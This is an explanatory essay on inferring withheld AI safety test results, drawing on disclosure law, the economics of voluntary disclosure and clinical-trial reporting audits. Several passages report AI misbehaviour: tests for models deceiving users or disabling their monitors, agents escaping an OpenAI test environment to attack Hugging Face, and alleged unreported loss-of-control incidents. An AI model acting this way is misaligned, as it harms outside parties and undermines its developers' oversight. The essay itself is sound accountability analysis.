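# How outsiders can infer what AI developers chose not to publish

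## What AI developers publish about safety and what can be missing

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others look for bad conduct by the model itself, such as deceiving users or switching off the software that monitors it. The company usually runs these tests on its own computers, often on versions of the model that nobody outside the company will ever use, and writes up the results. Most of what the public knows about a model's safety comes from that write-up.

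Developers have a good deal of discretion over whether to publish a negative finding, meaning a result unfavorable to their own model, safeguards or conduct. They often publish such findings, but they can also leave them out. Outsiders who suspect an omission can rarely repeat the test, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as a promised test that is missing from the write-up, a victim's account of an incident, an employee's testimony or a document from a lawsuit. This evidence is hard to interpret because a result can be missing for innocent reasons.

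### The documents and who writes them

The oldest of the documents is the model card, a short description of what a model does, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 while at Google. For the most capable models, it has grown into a long report on tests, risks and safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card. The company writes it and chooses what to include, and the contents differ a lot. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documents of five leading developers and found the most extensive safety-test sections in OpenAI's for GPT-5 and the most detailed reporting in Anthropic's for Claude 4.5. Across 100 model cards, technical categories were present more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones were often present less than 50% of the time.

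The pattern is similar lower down the market. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models for anyone to download. Nearly all (498) had a model card, but only 376 had any fields specific to safety. How much a card covered depended on which company had written it, and almost not at all on the model's popularity. These figures are based on counts of fields and keywords, so they measure only whether a card mentions a subject, and a card could score well and still omit the worst result.

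In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level. Outsiders value frameworks because they can check later system cards against them, but the promises tend to come with exceptions. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits the company to sharing evaluations and risk classifications publicly, "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information, but the company itself judges what is hazardous or sensitive.

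Anthropic also publishes risk reports, periodic assessments of the danger its models pose and how well its safeguards work. Its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has separate sections on redacting these reports and on external review. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power to request an external review, and that the Trust must approve the reviewers. This is a real check on Anthropic, but GovAI, a research organization, observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting."

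The last type of publication is the incident report, which describes something that went wrong. A company may publish one voluntarily or send one confidentially to an authority. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report on the attack, published that August, is the best-known example.

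### Four ways a result can be missing

A company might promise in its framework to test whether its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, then publish a system card with no clear result. At least four things could explain this.

- **The company never ran the test.** The release date arrived first, say, and the team relied on the previous model's result.
- **The company ran the test and did not report it.** The model did alarmingly well, and the card has no entry on the subject.
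- **The company reported the test in part.** The card gives the score with safeguards switched on and omits the much worse score without them.
- **The company reported the test late.** The full result appears in a revised card two months after customers began using the model.

Outsiders can't distinguish safety tests that went unpublished from tests that were never run. In the survey by Chae and colleagues, 124 of the 500 models lack safety-specific fields, and the model cards don't show how many of their developers tested anyway.

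A withheld finding is a negative finding that the developer had and could have published but did not. A company that never ran the test had no finding to withhold. It may have broken a promise, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Skipping a test for fear of the result is hardly better than hiding the result, but it is a different failing and requires different evidence. An unreported test counts as a withheld finding only if the result was unfavorable. If a company reports only part of a result, the omitted part counts. A result published late was a withheld finding for as long as the company could have published it but did not.

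To prove an unjustified omission, the accuser has to show that the result existed, that the developer had it at the relevant time, that it was unfavorable, that it was not made public, and that there was no legitimate reason to withhold it. Dated internal records can settle the first two points. The last is usually the hardest to prove. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes full transcripts of internal tests as useful to outside evaluators for spotting misleading results, but warns that they might reveal hazardous information. A company does nothing wrong by withholding a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon, but it would need a better reason to withhold the test score. To prove suppression, which means withholding a finding because it is unfavorable, the accuser also needs evidence of motive.

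In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI knew of more than 50 incidents it had not publicly disclosed, which would be partial reporting on a large scale. But no court has tested the allegations, and the totals don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were or whether OpenAI was still investigating some of them. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including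 detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

### What the law requires, and who gets to read it

Until recently, developers published nearly all of this voluntarily. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

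The table lists the main duties. The California entries follow the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the European ones follow Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act.

| Law | What the developer must produce | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| SB 53 | Transparency report, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | At or before release | The public |
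| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | State authorities |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Authorities |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including test results | Kept up to date | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
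| EU AI Act | Summary of the content used for training | When the model goes on the market | The public |
| EU AI Act | Report of a serious incident (systemic-risk models only) | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A system card can serve as the transparency report that California requires. In it, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the company wrote the framework, it has some say in what it must disclose. "Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or escape from control. A poor result on medical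 advice, for example, can fall outside that definition. A model that the company uses only internally needs no report, because the requirement applies on release.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature and justification of each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is one of the more useful provisions for outsiders, because a properly marked redaction at least shows that the developer withheld something. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue over violations of these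 disclosure duties, for up to $1 million per violation.

Under the incident rules, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Separate grounds cover catastrophic harm and a model's deception of its own developer. Because of these limits, the attack on Hugging Face apparently triggered no duty to report. The public cannot obtain companies' incident reports through records requests. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of these reports each year.

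The July 2025 draft of SB 53, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers to publish much more than the later version: the results of risk assessments rather than summaries, their assessments of internal use, and any limits they had placed on what outside testers could disclose. It would also have counted loss of control that damaged property as an incident. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that the bill grew weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

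Under European law, even more of the material goes to regulators. Of the documents in the table, the public gets only the summary of training content, which has little to do with safety tests. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, and they publish summaries of these documents where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A European regulator may therefore hold a result that the public cannot read. The company has not hidden that result from everyone, so anyone alleging concealment should specify whether they mean from the public or from regulators.

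*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended that the state widen incident reporting and cut the 15-day reporting window to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, had by then asked California to extend the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). None of these proposals is law yet.

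### The unknown total

Outsiders cannot reliably estimate how often a warning sign, such as a promised test missing from a system card, reflects a withheld finding. That would require a list of all withheld findings, including those that never came out, and no such list exists. Researchers can count only the cases that surfaced, which may not be representative of the rest.

Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead. Suppose developers withhold 100 findings, and 30 of them leave a visible signal. Another 20 signals are false alarms. Journalists and researchers investigate all 50 signals and confirm 15 withheld findings. Of the 70 findings that left no signal, 7 come out anyway, by accident or through a leak. An observer now knows of 22 withheld findings, 15 of which left a signal, and concludes that about 68% of withheld findings do. The true figure is 30%, and the estimate is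 too high because people investigated the signals, which made those findings more likely to come out.

The same observer will probably also underestimate how often the method is right. Only 15 of the 50 signals led to a confirmed case, so the method appears to be right 30% of the time, but 30 of the signals (60%) were correct. The other 15 correct signals were not confirmed, so nobody can tell them from the 20 false alarms.

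Better tools for reading published documents do not solve the problem of missing information. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes gathering scattered test results into one standard format, but it covers only what its users can derive from the published record, and an accurate but incomplete entry can pass its checks. Outsiders would benefit from a count that does not depend on what a company published or on what they happened to suspect. The figure of more than 80 incidents is a step towards such a count, though only for one kind of event at OpenAI. If the figure is right, the company had disclosed at most about a third of those incidents.

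Even that total came from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" known to it. OpenAI may also have missed some incidents. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The public would not hear about undetected incidents either, but they would not count as withheld findings, because the company did not know about them. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will give an official count of the reports the state has reviewed, but only for incidents that meet the law's narrow definition.

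## When silence is evidence of a bad result

An outsider who finds a gap in a system card has to decide how much to infer from it. Economists have studied the same problem in markets where sellers know more about a product than buyers do and choose what to disclose. In the simplest model, buyers should assume the worst about whatever a seller doesn't disclose. That conclusion depends on strong assumptions, and AI developers don't meet all of them, so their silence may be weaker evidence of a bad result.

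### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He can say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

Suppose a seller labels a box "at least six apples". Buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, the seller would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can conclude that a box with no label is empty. If it held three apples, the seller would have said so. Buyers therefore assume the worst that is consistent with the label, and the seller does best by stating the true number.

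Kevin Smith's Stanford course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the same logic one round at a time. In his example, students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each decides whether to reveal theirs.

1. Suppose that only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students average 2.9, so an employer treats each of them as a 2.9.
2. Every silent student with more than 2.9 now does better by speaking up. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45.
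3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 then speak up too, and the average falls to about 2.2.

This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling. Students disclose without being forced to, because each group that discloses makes silence look worse for the rest.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several facts about his product and can report or conceal each one. He also considered vague claims. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a wary buyer may infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. Similarly, if a developer reports in a system card that a model stayed below a danger threshold but omits the score, the reader has reason to suspect that the score was close to the threshold.

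The argument assumes that disclosure is truthful and costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information. For AI developers, truthfulness is the easiest assumption to defend, given SB 53's limits on false statements. The other two are much harder to defend. Milgrom acknowledged that he was assuming a lot about the buyer's knowledge. In his model, the buyer can check both the data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card can't check a statement like that.

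Milgrom also showed that if the salesman has N results and the buyer can take in only k of them, there is an equilibrium (a stable outcome in which neither side gains by changing its behavior) where the salesman reports the k best. Buyers can correct for this only if they know N, because they can then infer that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one. For example, if a developer runs 40 safety tests and describes ten, a reader who knows about all 40 should assume that the other 30 went no better than the worst of the ten.

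### When nobody outside knows whether the result exists

Milgrom suggested letting the number of results vary in a way the buyer could not verify, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal, such as their annual earnings forecasts. In the model Smith draws from this work, the manager may have no information and cannot credibly prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

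Let p be the probability that a company has no result, and μ the average result. The company publishes any result above some threshold T and withholds the rest. At the threshold, publishing and staying silent leave readers with the same impression, which gives Smith's condition:

T = [p·μ + (1 − p)·F(T)·E(x | x < T)] / [p + (1 − p)·F(T)]

F(T) is the share of results that fall below T, and E(x | x < T) is the average of those results. The right-hand side is the result a rational reader expects when the company publishes nothing. It blends the overall average, in case the company has no result, with the average of the hidden results, in case it is hiding one.

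In an invented example, a safety test is scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. The condition then simplifies to T = 100·√p / (1 + √p), where p is the probability readers assign to the company never having run the test, and T is the score below which the company can withhold the result. If readers put that probability at 20%, the company can withhold every score below about 31. Even at 1%, it can withhold every score below about 9.

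Readers in this model judge silent companies correctly on average. With p at 20%, they treat a silent company as if it had scored 31. About 55% of the silent companies are hiding a score, and those hidden scores average about 15. The other 45% never ran the test, and their models would have averaged 50. Because readers cannot tell the two groups apart, they overrate the companies that are hiding a score and underrate the ones that never ran the test.

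Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that after investors learn bad news from another source, managers sometimes release information showing that things are less bad than feared. This can reveal that the managers had been holding the information back.

In the invented test, suppose a company has a score of 25 and says nothing, because outsiders credit a silent company with a 31. Outside researchers then show that the model cannot score above 60. If every score up to 60 remains equally likely, outsiders will credit a silent company with only about 19, and the company does better by publishing its 25. An outsider who sees a mildly reassuring result appear soon after an embarrassing revelation has reason to ask when the company ran the test, since it may have done so only after the revelation.

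Inconclusive tests can also hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose information about quality is occasionally inconclusive. The seller discloses good findings and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad finding or an inconclusive one. Even if outsiders can prove that a developer ran a test, then, they can't be quite sure it got a usable answer.

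Companies can hide less when outsiders know more about what information they have. In a later model, from Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors have some chance of finding out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the firm's threshold for disclosure and the less it withholds. Investors in this model need to learn only that the firm has a result, not what the result is.

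### When publishing has a price

Unraveling also stops if disclosure is costly, even when everyone knows the company has the result. Verifying the result might be expensive, or the company might be harmed when competitors read it. In the standard model, which Smith attributes to Jovanovic and to Verrecchia, a company publishes only if the better impression is worth more than the cost c. The threshold T now satisfies T − c = E(x | x ≤ T).

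For the invented test, this gives T = 2c. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, the company withholds every score below 20. If it costs 30 points, the company withholds every score below 60, including some above-average ones. If it costs 50 points or more, the company publishes nothing, and outsiders can infer nothing about the score from its silence.

A company may withhold even an above-average result if publishing it would do harm. An AI developer's test report, for example, might reveal a trade secret or a dangerous technique. An outsider who ignores these harms will assume that every missing result is bad. If the company stays silent only because readers doubt that a result exists, it never hides an above-average result, because its threshold for publishing is always below the average.

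Smith cites research from other industries showing that firms frequently redact contracts that they must include in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors know that the missing text exists because they can see where it was blacked out. Smith also cites a study of conference calls in which managers sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts, locations and times because, according to the study, the answers would have revealed proprietary information. In both settings, the firms probably knew the facts they withheld, but those facts were not necessarily bad.

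A result may also be good for one audience and bad for another. Smith describes work by Wagenhofer (1990) in which good news pleases investors but encourages another party to act against the firm. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results. A high score on a hacking test could put an AI developer in this position, since it might attract customers but alarm regulators. An outsider should therefore consider which audience the company was trying to please before treating its silence as a sign of a bad result.

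### What people do with silence

In the models, readers are as suspicious as they should be. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed about each other.

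The senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Their withholding was therefore not just a failure to think the game through.

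An example with invented numbers shows how much a company can gain from such trust. In the example, everyone knows the company ran the earlier test, scored from 0 to 100, and publishing is free. Half the readers reason correctly about silence, while the trusting half assume a missing score is average, 50. If the company cares about the average impression, it will withhold every score below about 33. The hidden scores average about 17, so the trusting readers overestimate them by about 33 points on average. If all readers reasoned correctly, the company would gain nothing by hiding scores.

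The finding about feedback is worrying for AI safety. Players who receive repeated feedback can learn what silence usually means, but readers of system cards seldom find out what was left out, so they get few chances to correct a habit of trusting too much. However, real companies also have to consider their reputation, lawsuits and journalists, which a laboratory game leaves out.

Evidence from financial markets suggests that these pressures matter. Managers of public companies often publicly forecast bad earnings when they could have kept quiet. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which fitted voluntary disclosure models to data and found that the models could not account for how often managers did this. Smith attributes this to the models' assumption that managers care only about the short-term share price. A real manager may want a reputation for candor, or may fear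 a lawsuit for failing to disclose news promptly.

To make the strongest case for concealment, Grossman left such motives out by assuming that the seller would never deal with the buyer again. AI developers release one model after another to the same customers and regulators, and they do publish unfavorable findings. An outsider therefore can't assume that a company withholds every bad result, and needs to estimate how often it withholds bad results and how often it withholds good ones.

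### How far silence should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, turns those estimates into an answer. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer runs a particular safety test with probability 0.8, and the test comes out badly with probability 0.3. The developer withholds bad results with probability 0.7 and good ones with probability 0.2. The table applies these probabilities to 1,000 models.

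| | Models | Models with no published result |
|---|---|---|
| Test run, bad result | 240 | 168 |
| Test run, good result | 560 | 112 |
| Test never run | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 |

Before opening the system card, a reader should put the chance that a bad result exists at 24%, or 240 in 1,000. If the card is silent, the chance rises to 35%, or 168 in 480. But in nearly two thirds of silent cases there is no bad result, most often because the developer never tested the model.

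Now suppose the reader learns that the developer did run the test. That rules out the 200 untested models and leaves 280 unreported results, of which 168 are bad, so the chance of a bad result is now 60%. If the reader also learns that this developer withholds only 2% of its good results, the number of unreported good results falls from 112 to about 11, and the chance of a bad result rises to 94%.

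Neither piece of knowledge does nearly as much alone as the two do together:

| | Good results withheld 20% of the time | Good results withheld 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reader does not know whether the developer ran the test | 35% | 44% |
| Reader knows that the developer ran the test | 60% | 94% |

Silence can even be slightly reassuring. If the developer withholds good and bad results equally often, 70% of the time, a silent card lowers the chance of a bad result from 24% to 22%. Silence is then no evidence of how a test went, but it makes it more likely that the developer never ran one.

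An outsider should therefore first try to prove that the developer ran the test. A promise in a safety framework to run it is weak proof, because the company may have broken that promise. A dated internal record or a marked redaction that identifies the test is much stronger. Proof also puts pressure on the company, because it can no longer pass for a developer with nothing to report.

The outsider should then find out how often harmless results go unpublished. Once it is clear that the developer ran the test, the strength of silence as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which the developer withholds bad and harmless results. If it withholds 70% of bad results and 20% of harmless ones, a bad result is 3.5 times as likely as a harmless one to go unpublished. If it withholds only 2% of harmless results, a bad one is 35 times as likely. A low rate of withholding harmless results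 also makes the answer less sensitive to how often the developer withholds bad ones, which is the number outsiders know least about. If that number is 35% instead of 70%, the probability of a bad result falls only from 94% to 88% when 2% of harmless results are withheld, but from 60% to 43% when 20% are.

A rate as low as 2% is hard to establish, however. Suppose an outsider obtains a complete list of a developer's past tests and finds ten harmless results, all of them published. At 95% confidence, the developer could still be withholding up to 26% of its harmless results. To rule out any rate above 2%, the outsider would need about 150 harmless results, all of them published. The list would also have to come from a source other than the system cards, which leave out unpublished results. Even at 94%, the calculation gives only the chance that a bad result exists, and the developer may have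 had a legitimate reason to withhold it.

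## How medicine catches trial results that go unreported

In medicine, outsiders can often find out which results a published paper should contain. Many governments and leading journals require the people who run a clinical trial, an experiment that compares treatments in patients, to state publicly before they start what they will measure. Researchers have used these statements to identify results that never appeared in journals. In one case they also had the regulator's files, so they could work out how often the missing results were bad.

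### Comparing a paper with its plan

A trial's plan, called the protocol, names the outcomes the researchers will measure. Usually one or two are primary outcomes, which decide whether the treatment worked, and the rest are secondary. The researchers also enter the outcomes in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which dates each entry and keeps the earlier versions.

The date when researchers chose their main outcome matters because a trial that measures many outcomes can appear to show an effect by chance. If a treatment does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can report that one and leave out the other 19. Something similar happened in Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant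 paroxetine in children and teenagers. The drug did no better than a placebo on the eight outcomes in the protocol. After a first analysis, the researchers introduced 19 more outcomes, and the drug did better on four of them.

An auditor checks for outcome switching as follows.

1. Find the protocol dated before the trial began. If there isn't one, use the last registry entry from before that date.
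2. List every prespecified outcome, including when the researchers planned to measure it.
3. Search the paper and its appendices for each one.
4. Record whether it appears as planned, is missing, or has moved between primary and secondary.
5. List any outcomes in the paper that were not in the plan, and check whether the authors say that they are new.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) gives the example of an ultrasound treatment for tremor. The registry listed the severity of complications as the primary outcome and improvement in tremor as a secondary outcome. In the paper, the primary outcome was improvement in hand tremor after three months, so the main result was about benefit rather than harm. An auditor would record a missing primary outcome, a promoted secondary outcome and a change of timing.

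Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome. CONSORT, a reporting guideline that 585 journals endorse, allows changes after a trial has begun if researchers disclose and explain them in the paper. Auditors who follow CONSORT therefore count only undisclosed changes.

### What COMPare found

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Each trial took one to seven hours to check. One researcher coded the outcomes, a second verified the coding, and a senior academic then repeated the work.

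| | Primary outcomes | Secondary outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prespecified | 97 | 818 |
| Reported as planned | 74 | 450 |
| Reported, but moved to the other category | 4 | 1 |
| Not reported | 19 | 367 |

In all, 386 outcomes were missing, about 42% of those the researchers had promised. The papers also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. Most of the missing outcomes were secondary, but 13 of the 67 trials lacked at least one primary outcome.

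The team then tested whether journals would correct the record. It found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 trials and sent a letter about each one, within the journal's deadline and word limit. The journals published 23 (40%), with a median delay of 99 days. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven they received between them, at least online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. Only the *BMJ* formally corrected a trial's outcomes.

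Other audits have found much the same problem. The 2023 review combined 70 of them, covering 6,314 studies, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Of the studies with a discrepancy in any outcome, only 4% to 19% disclosed one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 27% of trials in gastroenterology and liver journals.

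### The dispute over the count

The journals and the authors objected to COMPare on several grounds, some better than others. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space to print every outcome. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the papers added almost as many outcomes as they dropped. The *New England Journal* also denied ever requiring authors to comply with CONSORT, although CONSORT listed it as an endorser.

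Editors at *Annals* argued that prespecified outcomes can turn out to be poor and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship." They also described COMPare's method as a search for exact word matches that relied on outdated registry entries. Goldacre and colleagues replied that they had looked for each outcome by hand, however it was worded, and had used the registry only when no early protocol was public, as was the case for all five *Annals* trials. They added that researchers were free to change poor outcomes as long as they disclosed the change.

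Twenty teams of trial authors also replied, and a companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, analyzed their replies. The team that ran PATHWAY-2, a blood pressure trial, said that they had fixed and published their analysis plan before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. If so, they could not have chosen the outcomes to suit the results. COMPare answered that CONSORT requires authors to disclose any change made after a trial begins, whatever the reason. That is a fair reading of CONSORT, but it means an innocent change counts as a discrepancy if the authors don't mention it.

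Another team objected that COMPare treated one measure taken at several times as several outcomes. COMPare defended this rule because researchers can select a favorable date as well as a favorable measure. But the rule greatly affects the totals. Of the 25 undeclared new outcomes COMPare counted in the *BMJ*'s three trials, 21 came from this team's paper. The number of discrepancies is therefore a poor guide to how badly a paper misleads its readers.

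The *New England Journal* also gave journalists a list of six supposed mistakes in COMPare's assessment of one trial. COMPare rejected all six, and said that in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. COMPare admitted two errors among its 756 discrepancies. In both, it had marked an outcome as missing that was in the text under different wording. The true number may be higher, since the team learned of these two only from feedback. But it had posted its coding sheets online, where trial authors, who had a strong reason to look for mistakes, could check them.

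COMPare measured undisclosed changes but did not try to establish why authors made them. In the audits that checked whether discrepancies favored statistically significant results, between 49% and 66% did. A mismatch is therefore good evidence that authors departed from their plan, but weak evidence that they did so to hide a bad result.

### The regulator's copy

COMPare started with published papers, so it could not detect a trial that nobody had published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) started instead with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. It must set out its methods in advance in a protocol, then report the results obtained with those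 methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyze themselves.

The team took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
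| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every paper would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. In the FDA's files, the success rate was 51%. The papers also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average effect, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Every drug still beat the placebo when the team combined each drug's trials, so selective reporting had inflated a real benefit.

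The FDA's files give the two rates an outsider needs to infer a trial's result from the lack of a paper. About 3% of the positive trials went unpublished (1 of 38), compared with 61% of the others (22 of 36), so a trial that was not positive was about 23 times as likely to go unpublished. If a doctor had known only that one of these trials existed and had no paper, the chance that it was not positive would have been 96% (22 in 23).

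Nobody could have calculated those rates from the journals, which gave no count of the missing trials. The 11 trials published as positive were just as hard to spot, because in nine of them the paper omitted the disappointing primary result and presented something else as the main finding. Statistical checks might not have helped either. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, funnel plots of the published data showed no warning sign, though such plots can sometimes reveal that small, unfavorable trials are missing.

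Even so, Turner and colleagues could not tell from the files whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so some of the 23 trials they counted as "unpublished" had probably appeared in a combined article. The label "published as positive" was partly the team's judgment, because few papers said which outcome was primary, and the team used whichever result the paper presented first.

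Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 paper by repeating the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Journals published seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) as negative. The update puts that figure at 11% for the older drugs, but the 2008 paper's count, three of 36, gives 8%. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect also fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

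Six of the other eight negative trials were never published, and five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone. The remaining two appeared only in a combined paper. Its analysis departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, which made the pooled result statistically significant. The individual trial results, neither of them significant, first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

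Between the two groups of drugs, journals began requiring registration, and a 2007 law required companies to post results publicly. The update suggests that these rules played a major part in the improvement, but acknowledges that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. Enforcement was weak. According to the update, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results uncollected.

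### When the original outcome gives a different answer

An auditor who finds a switched outcome still doesn't know what the original outcome would have shown. For PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, critics found out. The trial randomly assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care, alone or with one of three therapies. Its investigators reported that two of these, cognitive behavioral therapy and gradually increasing exercise, were moderately effective, and that more than a fifth of the patients who received them recovered.

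These reports did not always use the outcomes and analyses that White, Sharpe and colleagues (2007) set out in *Protocol for the PACE trial*. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018) reanalyzed the trial with methods closer to the protocol, using data obtained through a freedom of information request. In *Response*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) concluded from this work that the evidence for both therapies is weak on the original outcomes.

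The investigators Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) defended their findings in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They pointed out that an independent unit had randomized the patients, that only about 5% were lost to follow-up, and that the statistician who ran the main analysis did not know which treatment each patient had received. Wilshire and Kindlon regarded the protocol as binding, while the investigators, according to their critics, regarded it as a preliminary plan that researchers may improve as a trial goes on.

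The investigators' safeguards protect against favoring one treatment when assigning patients or analyzing results, but they don't show whether a new outcome is as demanding as the old one. A looser definition of recovery raises the recovery rate in every group, even if the statistician doesn't know who received which treatment. The detailed statistical plan is also of limited use for checking the changes, because Walwyn, Potts and colleagues did not publish it in a journal until 2013, six years after the protocol. The two sides never agreed about the therapies, but the released data allowed others to calculate the results for the original outcomes.

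### What the auditors needed

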